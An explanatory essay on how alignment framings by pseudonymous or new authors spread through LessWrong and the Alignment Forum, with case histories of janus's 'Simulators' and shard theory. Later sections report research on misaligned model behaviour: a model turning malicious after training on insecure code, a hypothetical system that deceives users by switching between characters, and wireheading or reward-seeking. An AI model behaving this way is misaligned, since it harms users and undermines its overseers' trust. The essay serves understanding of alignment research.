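# How alignment ideas from pseudonymous and new authors gain acceptance

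## How alignment ideas spread and how uptake is measured

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. The field is young, and much of its vocabulary first appeared in posts on two connected web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, rather than in journals. Some of the posts that changed how researchers talk came from authors without established reputations. Two of the best-known cases are the pseudonymous author janus's view of language models as simulators and shard theory, which describes values as learned influences that become active in particular contexts.

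Both are framings, meaning sets of concepts and words for thinking about a subject, and no single experiment could settle either. A framing may catch on because of a good argument, the author's reputation, or both. Reputation here means how reliable readers believe the author to be before they read the text, based on past work, employer, degree or endorsements. We need to know how a post reaches its readers before we can ask how far the argument can make up for a missing reputation.

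### Why the field writes posts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. Anyone can open an account and write about almost anything, and AI has become one of the site's main subjects. In 2018 the LessWrong team opened a narrower site, the AI Alignment Forum, which runs on the same code and database. Every post and comment on the forum also appears on LessWrong, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. Each site keeps its own karma, the score that posts and users collect from votes.

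The founders chose an online forum over an academic conference or journal because they expected it to provide faster and fuller peer review. Pablo (2022), in an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum (a related site for the effective altruism movement), quotes their reasoning, including that they might have put their effort into a conference or journal two decades earlier. A later FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, lists the advantages as immediate publication, ratings by many readers and easy linking. It also calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the problems or the methods. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

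Another, more practical reason was that many of the researchers the team wanted were already checking LessWrong, and earlier alignment forums had mostly failed to keep enough participants. An administrator explained this in reply to a complaint titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021).

*An Alignment Journal* (2026), a plan for a new peer-reviewed journal, describes traditional journals as slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences are quicker but favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding. Workshops accept alignment work but filter it poorly and give the author no formal publication. An essay that proposes a new way of looking at language models has no benchmark score to report, so it suits almost none of these venues. In their earlier announcement of the journal, Dan MacKinlay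 and Jess Riedel identify a lack of venues for work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference.

The planners also criticize the forums, where only the most popular work gets deep expert review. An unknown author therefore has to win attention before experts will check the argument closely. *The Alignment Journal*, a later update, gave October 2026 as the planned date for opening submissions to everyone, so the journal was not available for the framings of the early 2020s. At least one large laboratory has also started posting its work online. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduced its alignment blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper.

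### From submission to citation

Authors publish on LessWrong under a username, which can be a legal name or a pen name. Moderators screen the first posts of new accounts. They also decide whether a post goes on the front page, where visitors see it by default, or stays a "personal blogpost" that readers have to look for. Front-page posts should be of broad interest, not depend on recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. Every listing shows the author's name beside the title, so readers see it before deciding whether to click.

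Readers then vote, and this is the first stage at which standing formally counts, because a vote's weight depends on the voter's karma. The table that jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors maintain gives an ordinary vote 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 1 point from a voter with no karma, 3 at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 10 at 25,000, and 16 at the maximum of 500,000. A post that gains ten points may therefore have received ordinary votes from ten new users or a strong vote from one user with 25,000 karma. The first few votes matter because the site sorts its list of recent posts by a mixture of karma and age, so a post that gets no early votes moves down the list before most people can see it.

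A commenter on LessWrong's *Vote Strength* page recalls that the site weighted votes partly to keep sudden waves of new users from swamping its culture. The EA Forum has a similar system, and its users disagree about it in *Vote power should scale with karma*. One credits weighted votes with keeping moderation sustainable, while another objects that a couple of heavy downvotes can bury a reasonable comment. Both may well be right. A system that protects a culture from newcomers will also tend to favour what existing members already like, so a new author with an unfamiliar framing has to overcome those preferences.

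The moderators curate about three posts a week on average, marking each with a star and emailing it to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. A handful of people make this editorial decision, and it can give a little-known author an audience that would otherwise take years to build.

A post on alignment can also move up to the Alignment Forum. Members can publish there without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to it, so they decide a good deal of what the field's specialists see. In 2021 the forum had only 50 to 100 members, and it warned that even people who work on alignment professionally might not qualify. Non-members can submit posts for review. The forum promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection, and the post is visible on LessWrong in the meantime.

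After the first week or so, readers find a post mostly through links. A pingback is a link from another post on the same forum, and it works as an internal citation. In December 2023, LessWrong team member Raemon published a ranking of posts by pingback count.

The Annual Review comes later still, when a post is at least a year old. RobertM's announcement of the 2024 round, *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), gives the reason for having one. Mathematics has proofs and much of physics has decisive experiments, whereas most of what LessWrong discusses has neither, so somebody ought to go back to the posts that excited everyone and see whether they still make sense. The procedure has three phases:

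1. Users cast preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive ones to go on.
2. For a month, users write reviews of the surviving posts. A post without a review drops out.
3. Users cast final votes from a budget of 500 points. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45, prices that fit the formula n(n+1)/2. Each added unit of strength costs more than the last, and a voter can afford only eleven votes of strength 9.

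*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that, of 4,826 posts written in 2024, 671 were nominated, 196 had a review and a positive vote total, and 50 were selected for display. There were 363 voters, and the organisers multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so by the karma table someone with 25,000 karma counts for more than three times as much as someone with 100. Newcomers do not vote. For the previous round, Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, limited the vote to accounts opened before the start of the year under review.

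The first Review was also the only point on this path where the organisers tried to hide authors' names, which they removed from the voting page while shuffling the order of the posts. Later rounds dropped this to help people sort through the material, and Raemon remarked that voters know whose post it is once they start reading anyway. That is true for voters who open the post, but less so for those who vote from memory, which the instructions for the preliminary phase encourage.

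Some users doubt that the Review can do what RobertM wants from it. One commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* pointed out that the process selects for the best posts and includes no attempt to falsify anything, and suggested an "anti-review" for popular posts that turned out to be wrong. Another noted that a critical review can backfire, because any review helps a post reach the final vote. The organisers partly address this by showing well-received critical reviews next to the winning posts.

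Outside the forum, the last step is citation in a paper. For example, *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists an Alignment Forum post about problems with AI debate in its bibliography alongside conference papers and preprints.

### Pen names, newness and contacts

Using a pen name, being new and lacking contacts have different effects, and an author can have one without the others. They are easy to treat as a single handicap because an unknown author often has all three.

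A pseudonymous author publishes under a lasting pen name and can build a reputation under it through karma, vote weight and a readership. An anonymous author with no lasting name cannot. Readers can judge a pseudonymous author's track record without knowing the author's employer or degree. In a listing of LessWrong's top posts of 2025, titotal's critique of a well-known AI forecast has 372 points and appears directly above a post by Wei Dai with 370. Some pseudonymous authors are established and well connected, such as Raemon, who helps run the Annual Review.

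A newcomer is someone with little earlier published work in alignment, whatever their standing in another field. Newcomers can be very well connected. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, the administrator who had approved the latest batch of members listed the usual pathways: having good comments promoted from LessWrong, having a name the administrator already recognised for good alignment work, or attending an event whose attendees the team thinks should be members. A student with almost no publications can get in through the last pathway by attending the right summer programme.

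The 2021 complaint, by contrast, came from a published researcher who had co-written a review of interpretability research, with summaries of 70 papers, that appeared on the Alignment Forum. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* opens by saying that the researcher was refused membership after "a long and opaque process". The researcher had applied three times, had reached the team only through a personal connection, and could not answer comments on the review. The researcher added that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Forum.

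The administrator apologised and attributed the blocked comments to a software bug that affected co-authors, but conceded less about membership. Members are closer to curators than to authors because they can promote anyone's work, so the team invites almost nobody without a long record and a good deal of trust. Most researchers the team had consulted also did not want an open forum. This is a reasonable defence of the filter, but it also supports the researcher's point, because the team more easily trusts people it already knows. The author did not use a pen name and was not new to research, but lacked the right contact.

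### The four stages of uptake

Uptake is other people's use of an idea. It has four stages: people read the idea, adopt its terms, credit its author, and test its claims or build on them. The order is rough, since someone can test a claim without using its original terms.

No single number measures every stage of uptake. Karma and comments give some indication of how many people read a post, but karma also depends on readers' voting weight, and LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, not what they believe. A text search can find where other writers have adopted the post's terms. Pingbacks and citations record credit, but they also include links from people who think the post is wrong. To tell whether later work builds on the idea, someone has to read that work and see whether it includes an experiment, extends the argument or only mentions the idea in passing.

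An idea can succeed at one stage of uptake and fail at another, as an invented case shows. Suppose that "Larkspur", a pen-named newcomer, argues in a post that chatbots turn evasive mainly on questions that people in their training text also avoided, and calls this "inherited silence". The moderators curate the post and thousands of people read it. Within a year, commenters use "inherited silence" for any refusal, and a company blog uses the phrase without a link. Larkspur has gained readers and supplied a phrase but mostly missed out on credit, and nobody has checked whether evasive answers do cluster on those questions. Suppose instead that the post got only nine points, but one graduate student took an interest, ran the experiment and cited Larkspur in a paper. The post would look like a failure by every count on the forum, but the idea would have done better at being tested, the stage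 that matters most for knowing whether it is true.

### Two difficulties of inference

Studies of real cases have a selection problem because people study posts that became famous. Posts of equal merit by unknown authors that nobody read are left out, and without them the success rate is unknown. As a hypothetical example, suppose pseudonymous authors wrote 10 of the 50 winning posts in the 2024 Review. The same list of winners is consistent with very different success rates, depending on how many of that year's 4,826 posts these authors wrote. If they wrote 2,400, their success rate was about 0.4%, a quarter of everyone else's. If they wrote only 480, it was about 2.1%, more than double everyone else's.

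The other problem is that there is no measure of an argument's quality independent of its reception. Showing that a good argument succeeded despite its author's lack of reputation requires knowing that the argument was good, and the evidence for that is mostly votes, links, reviews and citations from readers who could see the author's name. A successful test of a claim would be better evidence, but framings seldom contain claims precise enough to test, and a claim is tested only if someone takes an interest in it.

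The post "Thoughts on Human Models", co-written by Scott Garrabrant, an established researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that building AI systems that model people carries dangers. When it placed low in the *2019 Review*, a colleague called it one of the roughly five most important LessWrong posts of the previous five years for people working on AI safety. Garrabrant replied that he had been pushing the idea for years, including at conferences, and guessed that it failed to spread because it offered no alternative plan. Another commenter went through the arguments one by one and found most of them unconvincing. Garrabrant's reputation was not enough to spread the idea, but the low ranking doesn't show whether voters overlooked an important post or correctly marked down a weak one, because that depends on who is right about human models.

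## Case history: the simulators view of language models

The argument about human models didn't spread despite Garrabrant's reputation, but the view in "Simulators" did. Janus posted this long essay to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 2 September 2022, and a little over a year later Nature published a paper that presented much the same view.

The essay is about base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as assistants. When it was written, the best-known base model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and ChatGPT did not exist. Base models behave oddly compared with assistants. Given an instruction, a base model may write three more instructions instead of following it, because instructions often come in lists.

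### Why the older categories fitted badly

Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others worked out much of alignment theory before any AI system was capable enough to need it. They mostly pictured an agent, a machine whose behaviour follows from a goal, but they also named some alternatives. An oracle gives true answers to questions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and a tool does one particular job. Janus considered each of these and argued that a base model is none of them, although the right prompt can make it act like any of them.

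Whether a base model is an agent was the hard question, because base models produce text full of planning and persuasion. In reinforcement learning, where training rewards a network for the results of its actions, the network and the goal-seeking agent are the same thing, and people had come to assume this was always true. In a base model, they are separate. A story may contain four characters with different goals, who all disappear when the scene changes, while the network that produced them does not change.

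The best argument in the essay is probably Janus's reply to the objection that the network is still an agent, one that cares only about predicting text. We would expect such an agent to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict and to resist being switched off. But training doesn't push a base model towards either behaviour, because the model's output has no effect on the text it sees afterwards. The model receives text that people have already written and gives probabilities for the next word, and the training algorithm then adjusts its weights according to how much probability it gave to the actual next word.

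Janus contrasts this with a type of image generator that is trained to fool a second network. One such generator always drew anime characters with their hands out of sight. Hands are difficult to draw, and this generator could leave them out because it determined what went into its pictures. A base model in training can't skip the difficult parts of the text it is given to predict.

The oracle category fails because training rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If a question appears in the style of a forum where people confidently get things wrong, the accurate prediction is a wrong answer. Janus relays a user's report that the model immediately gave the correct answer after the user told it to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the model is unable to do something, because another prompt might have done better. The genie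 category fails because following orders is only one of many patterns in human writing, and the tool category fails because nobody trained the base model for any one job.

Janus also considered "behaviour cloning", the machine-learning term for copying a skill from recordings of someone performing it. The term fits poorly because a base model can continue situations that nobody recorded. To show that a predictor can outdo the examples it learned from, janus cited the Decision Transformer, wrongly saying that it had reached top results after training on random play. A commenter who had run those experiments reported that, with only random data, the system got 4% of the performance it reached with expert data. The example that janus called "supreme" therefore doesn't support the claim that predictors can outdo their examples, though the claim may still be true, since a model can combine what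 many writers knew separately.

### One prompt, step by step

Janus's own category is the simulator, which is the model used as a rule for continuing text. A simulacrum is a character or process that appears in the text. A GPT model wrote part of the published definition of simulators, after Janus prompted it with a list of definitions for agents, oracles, genies and tools that ended with the heading "Simulators".

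A language model might be given the prompt "Nora wanted to sell the house before winter, and her brother Felix wanted to stop her. On Monday Nora rang the estate agent. On Tuesday Felix". The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In this simplified example, only two tokens are possible: "hid", with probability 0.4, and "rang", with probability 0.6. A separate piece of code picks one at random according to those probabilities. If it picks "hid", the code adds that word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating the process adds "the" and then "keys". A few sentences later, the same weights that produced Felix's action produce Nora's phone call to a locksmith.

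Felix and Nora have conflicting goals. The model can't have both, and there is no reason to attribute either to it. If the next sentence were "That night the house burned down", it would end both plans, and nothing in the model's training would have made it avoid that sentence. Felix and Nora are simulacra, and so is the housing market if the story describes it, even though a housing market has no goals.

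The scoring rule explains why the probabilities come out as they do. If the model gave probability q to the token that actually followed, its loss is −ln q, so a confident wrong guess costs a great deal. Suppose that in texts like this one Felix hides something 40% of the time and rings someone 60% of the time. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of

−0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

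A model that gives 0.1 to hiding the keys and 0.9 to the other move has an average loss of about 0.98. Predicting the true frequencies, 0.4 and 0.6, gives the lowest average loss. An agent working on Felix's behalf would find out which move was better and always make it, but the predictor has to give hiding the keys a probability of 40%, even if it is a silly plan.

Janus draws the "prediction orthogonality thesis" from this. The name refers to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can combine more or less any level of intelligence with any goal. Janus's version is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power. Felix could be a fool or a brilliant property lawyer. As the model improves, it predicts a foolish Felix more accurately without making him less foolish. If Felix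 is a brilliant lawyer, the quality of his letters is limited by how well the model can work out the law.

The thesis assumes, as janus states, that the computation inside the trained network is aimed at prediction. It would not cover a network that training had given some other aim and that happened to predict well. Alignment researchers call this the problem of inner alignment, and the essay leaves it for later.

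Readers seem to remember the comparison with physics best. The laws of physics govern how a student's pen moves during an exam, but if the student fails, nobody concludes that those laws don't know the material, and another student can pass under the same laws. According to janus, saying "GPT got the question wrong" similarly confuses the rule with one of the things it produced.

Little of this was entirely new. Janus quotes a short 2019 post by Gurkenglas and a remark by the philosopher David Chalmers that express similar ideas, and the computer scientist Jacob Andreas published a related account in 2022.

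### How unknown was janus?

At the top of the essay, before the summary, janus thanks eight people by name for feedback on drafts, including Evan Hubinger, Johannes Treutlein and Leo Gao. Janus also mentions doing the work while at Conjecture, an alignment start-up. Hubinger was already an established researcher who had helped to introduce the idea of inner alignment. A reader who had never heard of janus therefore learned, before reaching any argument, that a company in the field employed the writer and that named people had read the drafts.

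Two footnotes also suggest that Janus had access to well-known people in the field. In one, Janus mentions asking Andrej Karpathy, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, whether he had thought about where language modelling might lead when he wrote an early tutorial on it. Karpathy said he hadn't. In the other, Janus reports a conversation with Gwern, a widely read pseudonymous writer on AI. Janus later wrote that the essay would probably not exist without the "insistent encouragement" of other people.

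Janus used a pen name but had contacts. It is less clear whether janus was a newcomer. Janus dates most of the ideas to about two years before publication, and describes sessions with GPT-3 that ran to hundreds of pages, at a time when many alignment theorists had hardly used such a model. That is a good deal of experience, but a stranger could have looked up almost none of it.

The essay's argument and janus's contacts both contributed to its success, and this one case gives no way to separate their effects. The people thanked in the acknowledgements for comments didn't necessarily agree with the essay, and janus presumably met several of them through work with language models. If so, the quality of janus's thinking led to the contacts, which then helped the essay.

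Draft readers can also help by improving the text, though Janus didn't always follow their advice. One reader found the passage about exam-takers unnecessary and confusing, but Janus kept it. After publication, a commenter singled out the discussion around that passage as the part that had made things clear.

LessWrong's moderators contributed to the essay's acceptance by curating it. The moderator who announced the decision said the main reason was that the essay had left them less confused about language models, and also praised its boldness. Both reasons concern the content, although the moderator had also read the top two lines.

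### What later authors took from it

Scott Alexander's essay came out in January 2023. Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten has a very large readership, had been well known around LessWrong for years. He names janus in his opening and gives janus full credit for the view. He keeps agents, genies and oracles, as well as the comparison with physics. He leaves out tools, behaviour cloning and the formal parts, which are the scoring rule and the prediction orthogonality thesis.

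Alexander also explained how the simulators view applies to ChatGPT, which had come out since janus's post. ChatGPT had extra training in which people rated its answers, and Alexander had thought this turned it from a simulator into a sort of oracle or genie. He changed his mind after reading a remark by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that ChatGPT is a GPT model simulating one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. On this account, the ratings only determine which character the model simulates.

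In simplifying Janus's claim, Alexander left out that it was conditional on inner alignment. He wrote that GPT "just genuinely isn't an agent" and that no future improvement in text prediction should change this. He did acknowledge that he did not know whether the simulator view helped with alignment in ways that thinking about agents directly would not.

Alexander lent janus his reputation and also wrote a much easier text. Even with Alexander's fame, janus would have lost some readers, because "Simulators" is hard to read. Nostalgebraist, who admired it, complained of its forum jargon and knew of someone who gave up on it at the first attempt. Another blogger sent it to friends, decided it was too dense to compete with magazine articles about ChatGPT, and wrote a popular version whose thesis, by the blogger's own account, came entirely from janus. An unknown writer as clear as Alexander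 might have reached many of the readers Alexander did.

"Conditioning Predictive Models", by Hubinger and colleagues, followed in February 2023. It examines how people could safely get useful work out of a powerful predictor by conditioning it, which means choosing the prompt so that the most likely continuation is the one you want. For instance, one might prompt a model with the heading of an alignment paper from some future year and let it write the paper. Hubinger and colleagues warn that an AI system may well be writing such papers by then, so the model might predict what a misaligned AI would write. This warning relies on janus's distinction between the predictor, which can be harmless, and what it predicts, which may not be.

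The paper drops most of janus's vocabulary. Its list of things a language model might be includes a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans, but it mostly uses a different item on the list, a predictive model of the world. Credit is hard to divide. Hubinger and Treutlein had both commented on janus's drafts, and "Simulators" points readers to recent posts on conditioning by Hubinger, Treutlein and Adam Jermyn, who all went on to co-write the paper. This work was already under way in September 2022. Janus gave it a more general setting and probably more readers, and also got ideas from it.

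"Role-Play with Large Language Models", by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, brought the simulators view into academic publication, first as a preprint in May 2023 and then as a Nature article that November. Shanahan was a professor at Imperial College London who also worked at Google DeepMind. The paper adopts janus's terms "simulator" and "simulacra" and cites janus under the pen name. Its purpose is narrower. It aims to describe chatbots in everyday psychological words without ascribing human traits to the network, and proposes doing so by saying that the chatbot plays a role.

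The paper uses the game of twenty questions as its example. A human player thinks of an object and keeps it in mind, but a chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have chosen one. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The paper concludes that the model maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. It makes little use of the large speculations about superintelligence in "Simulators", or of that essay's argument about training incentives.

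Janus was surprised that Nature accepted the paper, because neither it nor "Simulators" makes the kind of claim that academics usually consider substantial. The remark is modest but fair. Nature published the framing after an established professor applied it to the problem of how to talk about chatbots, which the journal's readers already faced.

By February 2026 the idea had appeared in a developer's account of its own products. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how its authors and others at Anthropic think about the company's assistant, Claude. During pre-training, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The authors say these ideas are not original to them and name six predecessors, in this order: Andreas, janus, Hubinger and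 colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, Steven Byrnes, and nostalgebraist, whose long essay "the void" appeared in 2025.

The paper says "persona" instead of "simulacrum", but it keeps the distinction between the model and the characters it simulates. It also keeps the comparison with physics. On one of the views it discusses, the model no more controls the Assistant than the laws of physics control people. The paper mainly adds evidence. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This would be strange if training changed only coding habits, but it makes sense if training also changes what sort of character the model simulates, because a programmer who plants security holes without being asked is probably malicious. The wider effect disappears when the user's prompt in the same training examples asks for insecure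 code, which fits this explanation, since a programmer who does as requested has shown no sign of malice.

At this point the idea has reached the last stage of uptake, where others test it and build on it. Janus did almost none of that work, having planned further posts but published little follow-up to the essay on the forum.

### The dispute in the Annual Review

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed "Simulators" around the end of 2023, when the site's Annual Review covered posts from 2022. He wrote that the post's core thesis was wrong and that he had seen many people draw confident false conclusions from it.

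Habryka understood a simulator as something that predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and then stepping it forward in time. He doubted that language models do this with the people and events behind their training text. His main example, taken from Yudkowsky, uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A web page might give a hash followed by its preimage, the text that produced it. The person who made the page started with the text, computed the hash, and pasted the hash first. A model reading the page in order would have to reverse the function to predict the text. Simulating the person's thinking would not help, because the person never had to reverse the function.

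Very few web pages look like this, and current models can't invert a good hash. The example still shows that predicting a text can be a different and much harder task than writing it. Habryka inferred that a model does a lot of ordinary problem-solving unlike the process that created the text.

Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and that they probably don't step a simulation forward internally, and he conceded that janus could have picked a better word. But he thought it mattered more that none of the categories in Bostrom's 2014 list (oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools) fit the systems that had actually arrived. Fitting a curve to the whole internet had turned out to copy a good deal of human intelligence, which would have sounded mad in 2014.

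Charlie Steiner, another commenter, gave the most exact version of the defence. In Steiner's view, "GPT is a simulator" should mean that generating text with GPT is a simulation, in which the state is the text so far and GPT supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. It should not mean that GPT contains a model of the Earth and runs it forward to predict what people will type. On this reading, the hash is not a counterexample, because the rule has to take the text from the hash to the preimage, and a finite model will have a poor rule for that step.

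Habryka then asked what this version rules out, since almost any program that feeds its output back into itself would count. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, steps through board positions, but calling it a simulator doesn't explain how it plays. Steiner answered that you can't show AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and have it continue like Carlsen. AlphaZero is trained only to win, which removes such variety, while a base model's training preserves it. Steiner also conceded that "simulator" is no more accurate than "next-token predictor", but said that people can think faster with it.

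Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, offered a practical rule for guessing what a base model will write. One works out which real process most probably produced the text so far, then asks what that process would produce next. Shah noted that the rule is false if taken literally, since a document may continue with the prime factors of a huge number and the model won't find them, but still thought it a good first approximation. Habryka thought the rule did little more than describe the model's training task. Habryka eventually accepted that Shah had drawn none of the bad inferences, and Shah agreed that many other people had.

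People did draw bad inferences from the simulators view. LessWrong's summary page for "simulator theory" stated that the model learns the mechanics underlying our world, which Shah called an overclaim. A paper published by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, credits the term "simulacra" to janus and states a "simulator hypothesis" that a strongly optimised text predictor will simulate the causal processes behind the text. Steiner labelled almost exactly this claim a mistaken reading. Habryka had also met people who used the essay to argue that base models could have no awareness of their own situation, or that language models could never do better than humans. The second claim contradicts janus's text, which says that something able to predict everyone is more formidable than any person it predicts.

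The defenders have the better case about what "Simulators" claims. The simulator/simulacrum distinction doesn't require any inner re-enactment, and janus calls these simulations "behavioral" and incomplete. But Habryka is right about the wording. The essay also says that training pushes models to reverse-engineer the "physics" of their data, so even a careful reader could come away believing that the network contains a small Earth. Habryka is also right that the safe reading gives up a good deal of content. If the transition rule may include any sort of problem-solving, calling it a simulation doesn't explain how the model solves problems.

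Some expectations about behaviour remain from the simulators view. A base model's abilities and apparent opinions should vary greatly with the prompt, so a failure under one prompt should be weak evidence of a general inability. Training on prediction alone should not reward a model for steering the world towards predictable text. Joe Collman had recommended much the same approach in the original comments. He worried that people would argue that GPT must have some property because it is a simulator and simulators have that property. He preferred that they suspect GPT has the property and then check.

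In a review of Janus's own essay, Janus said that it mostly put obvious things into words, and that people who found it controversial had mostly misread it. Nostalgebraist also found it obvious at first. But before reading it, nostalgebraist had needed a separate argument against each wrong-sounding claim about GPT, and afterwards could give the same short answer to all of them. Many readers evidently learned the essay's terms without changing how they thought. Nostalgebraist found it odd that people kept agreeing with the short answer and then making the same mistakes.

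### After reinforcement learning

The case for calling a base model a simulator depends on the model not generating the text it trains on, and on nobody scoring the consequences of its outputs. Neither condition holds in reinforcement learning, where the model writes whole answers or works through long tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Janus anticipated this and listed it among the essay's open questions.

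In the comments janus also gave a reason to think that the simulator might survive. Developers who train on human ratings often add a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer x, r(x) for the reward, and β for the weight of the penalty. The ideal result of such training gives x a probability proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

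With β = 1, this has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward acts as evidence about what kind of text this is. A model trained this way would still be a predictor, but its predictions would also reflect that evidence.

janus went on to say that practice differs from this. Anthropic had published a penalty weight (β) of 0.001, which is like counting the same evidence a thousand times. Suppose the base model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.01. With β = 1, the better answer becomes about 1% more likely than the other. With β = 0.001, it becomes e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, times as likely. Training also stops well before the ideal result, so the final model depends on the route training took. The formula therefore shows only that reinforcement learning could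 in principle leave a simulator in place.

By 2026 there was some direct evidence, and it was mixed. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual chat formatting. The model continued the request as if it were a fragment of a computer file, much as a base model would. They also cite a finding that under 1% of the internal features in one trained model were new, with the rest inherited from the base model.

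Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They wrote a user's message proposing that a coin toss decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes (a probability puzzle) and one that it strongly dislikes (planning the poisoning of a city's water), and stopped the message just before the result. The model therefore had to continue the user's words rather than speak as the Assistant. It wrote "heads", the result that led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model behind it typically gave about even odds. A pure predictor would have no reason to favour one side of a coin. They suggest several explanations, among them that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, or that the model itself has acquired preferences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

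Marks and colleagues describe a further possibility that challenges janus's distinction itself. They imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, both characters are honest, but the system as a whole deceives its user. Examining each character would not reveal the fault, because it lies in the mechanism that chooses between them.

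The authors set out a range of views on how much such machinery there might be. These run from the trained model still being a neutral engine, with all the goals belonging to its characters, to it being an alien agent that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. The authors don't choose between these views. They report that developers substantially scaled up this later training during 2025, and that they themselves had no sense that the persona view predicted Claude's behaviour any worse as a result. They describe this impression as an intuition, and they work for the company that makes Claude.

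As a description of base models, janus's view has held up well. For models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, it is a useful first guess that may be becoming less accurate. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier training to leave more room for goals that belong to no character. They suggest the view might fail first for systems that developers train on work no human character in the training text could do, such as reading industrial sensors or running machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

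## Case history: shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner posted "The shard theory of human values" on 4 September 2022, two days after Janus's "Simulators". They asked how a learning system, whether a child or a machine, comes to want anything. They proposed that learning builds values out of many small influences on decisions, which they call shards. Each shard becomes active only in certain situations.

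The post belongs to a series of twelve that Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) collected under the title *Shard Theory*. The series starts from people because human learning is the only process known to produce human values. Pope explained the reasoning in 2023 on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, by comparing it to copying a painting without knowing which of its features matter. A photograph gets every colour right, but a second painter may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork, even if nobody thought to ask for it. Nobody can list everything that human values contain, so Pope would like AI systems to acquire values by a process as close as possible to the human one.

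### From reward to values

Shard theory assumes that genes build the brain's reward circuits and a few reflexes but leave most of the cortex nearly random at birth. The cortex then learns to predict upcoming sensory input, and it also learns by reinforcement, in which a reward strengthens whatever led to it.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby grabs a pouch of juice that happens to be in front of it and drinks. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the impulse to grab and drink whenever juice is in view. This impulse is a very simple juice shard, and it does nothing when no juice is around.

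Meanwhile the baby has been learning to predict its surroundings, so it has some idea of where things are when it can't see them. One day it turns around, finds the juice pouch behind it and drinks. The reward also strengthens turning around when the baby believes juice is behind it. This connects the shard to the baby's picture of the room, and after many such episodes the baby can make crude plans, choosing a movement because it expects to bring juice into view.

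Other shards, for toys or for friendly adults, grow at the same time. A baby that kept turning between the juice and the adult would get neither, so learning favours plans that settle the conflict. Pope and Turner describe each active shard as bidding for plans of the kind that used to lead to juice, or to company, and the planning process has to produce one course of action from these bids.

According to shard theory, an adult's values form in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, uses the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. The resulting friendship shard becomes active again when the friend is nearby. On this theory, to value friendship is to have shards like this one. That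 would explain why people's values are so uneven. For example, someone may be generous to a friend in the room but forget to answer the same friend's letters.

The theory doesn't specify how strong each bid is or how the bids combine. LawrenceC wrote a sympathetic summary in December 2022 but found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying the shards in a given network. Soares, whose objections are discussed below, awarded the summary a $3,000 prize.

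### Do trained systems want reward?

The reward in reinforcement learning is a number, and many alignment researchers expected a very capable system trained this way to end up pursuing the number itself. It might take control of whatever delivers the reward and trigger it forever, which the field calls wireheading. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the post in the series with the most karma, argues that this is not the default outcome. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward.

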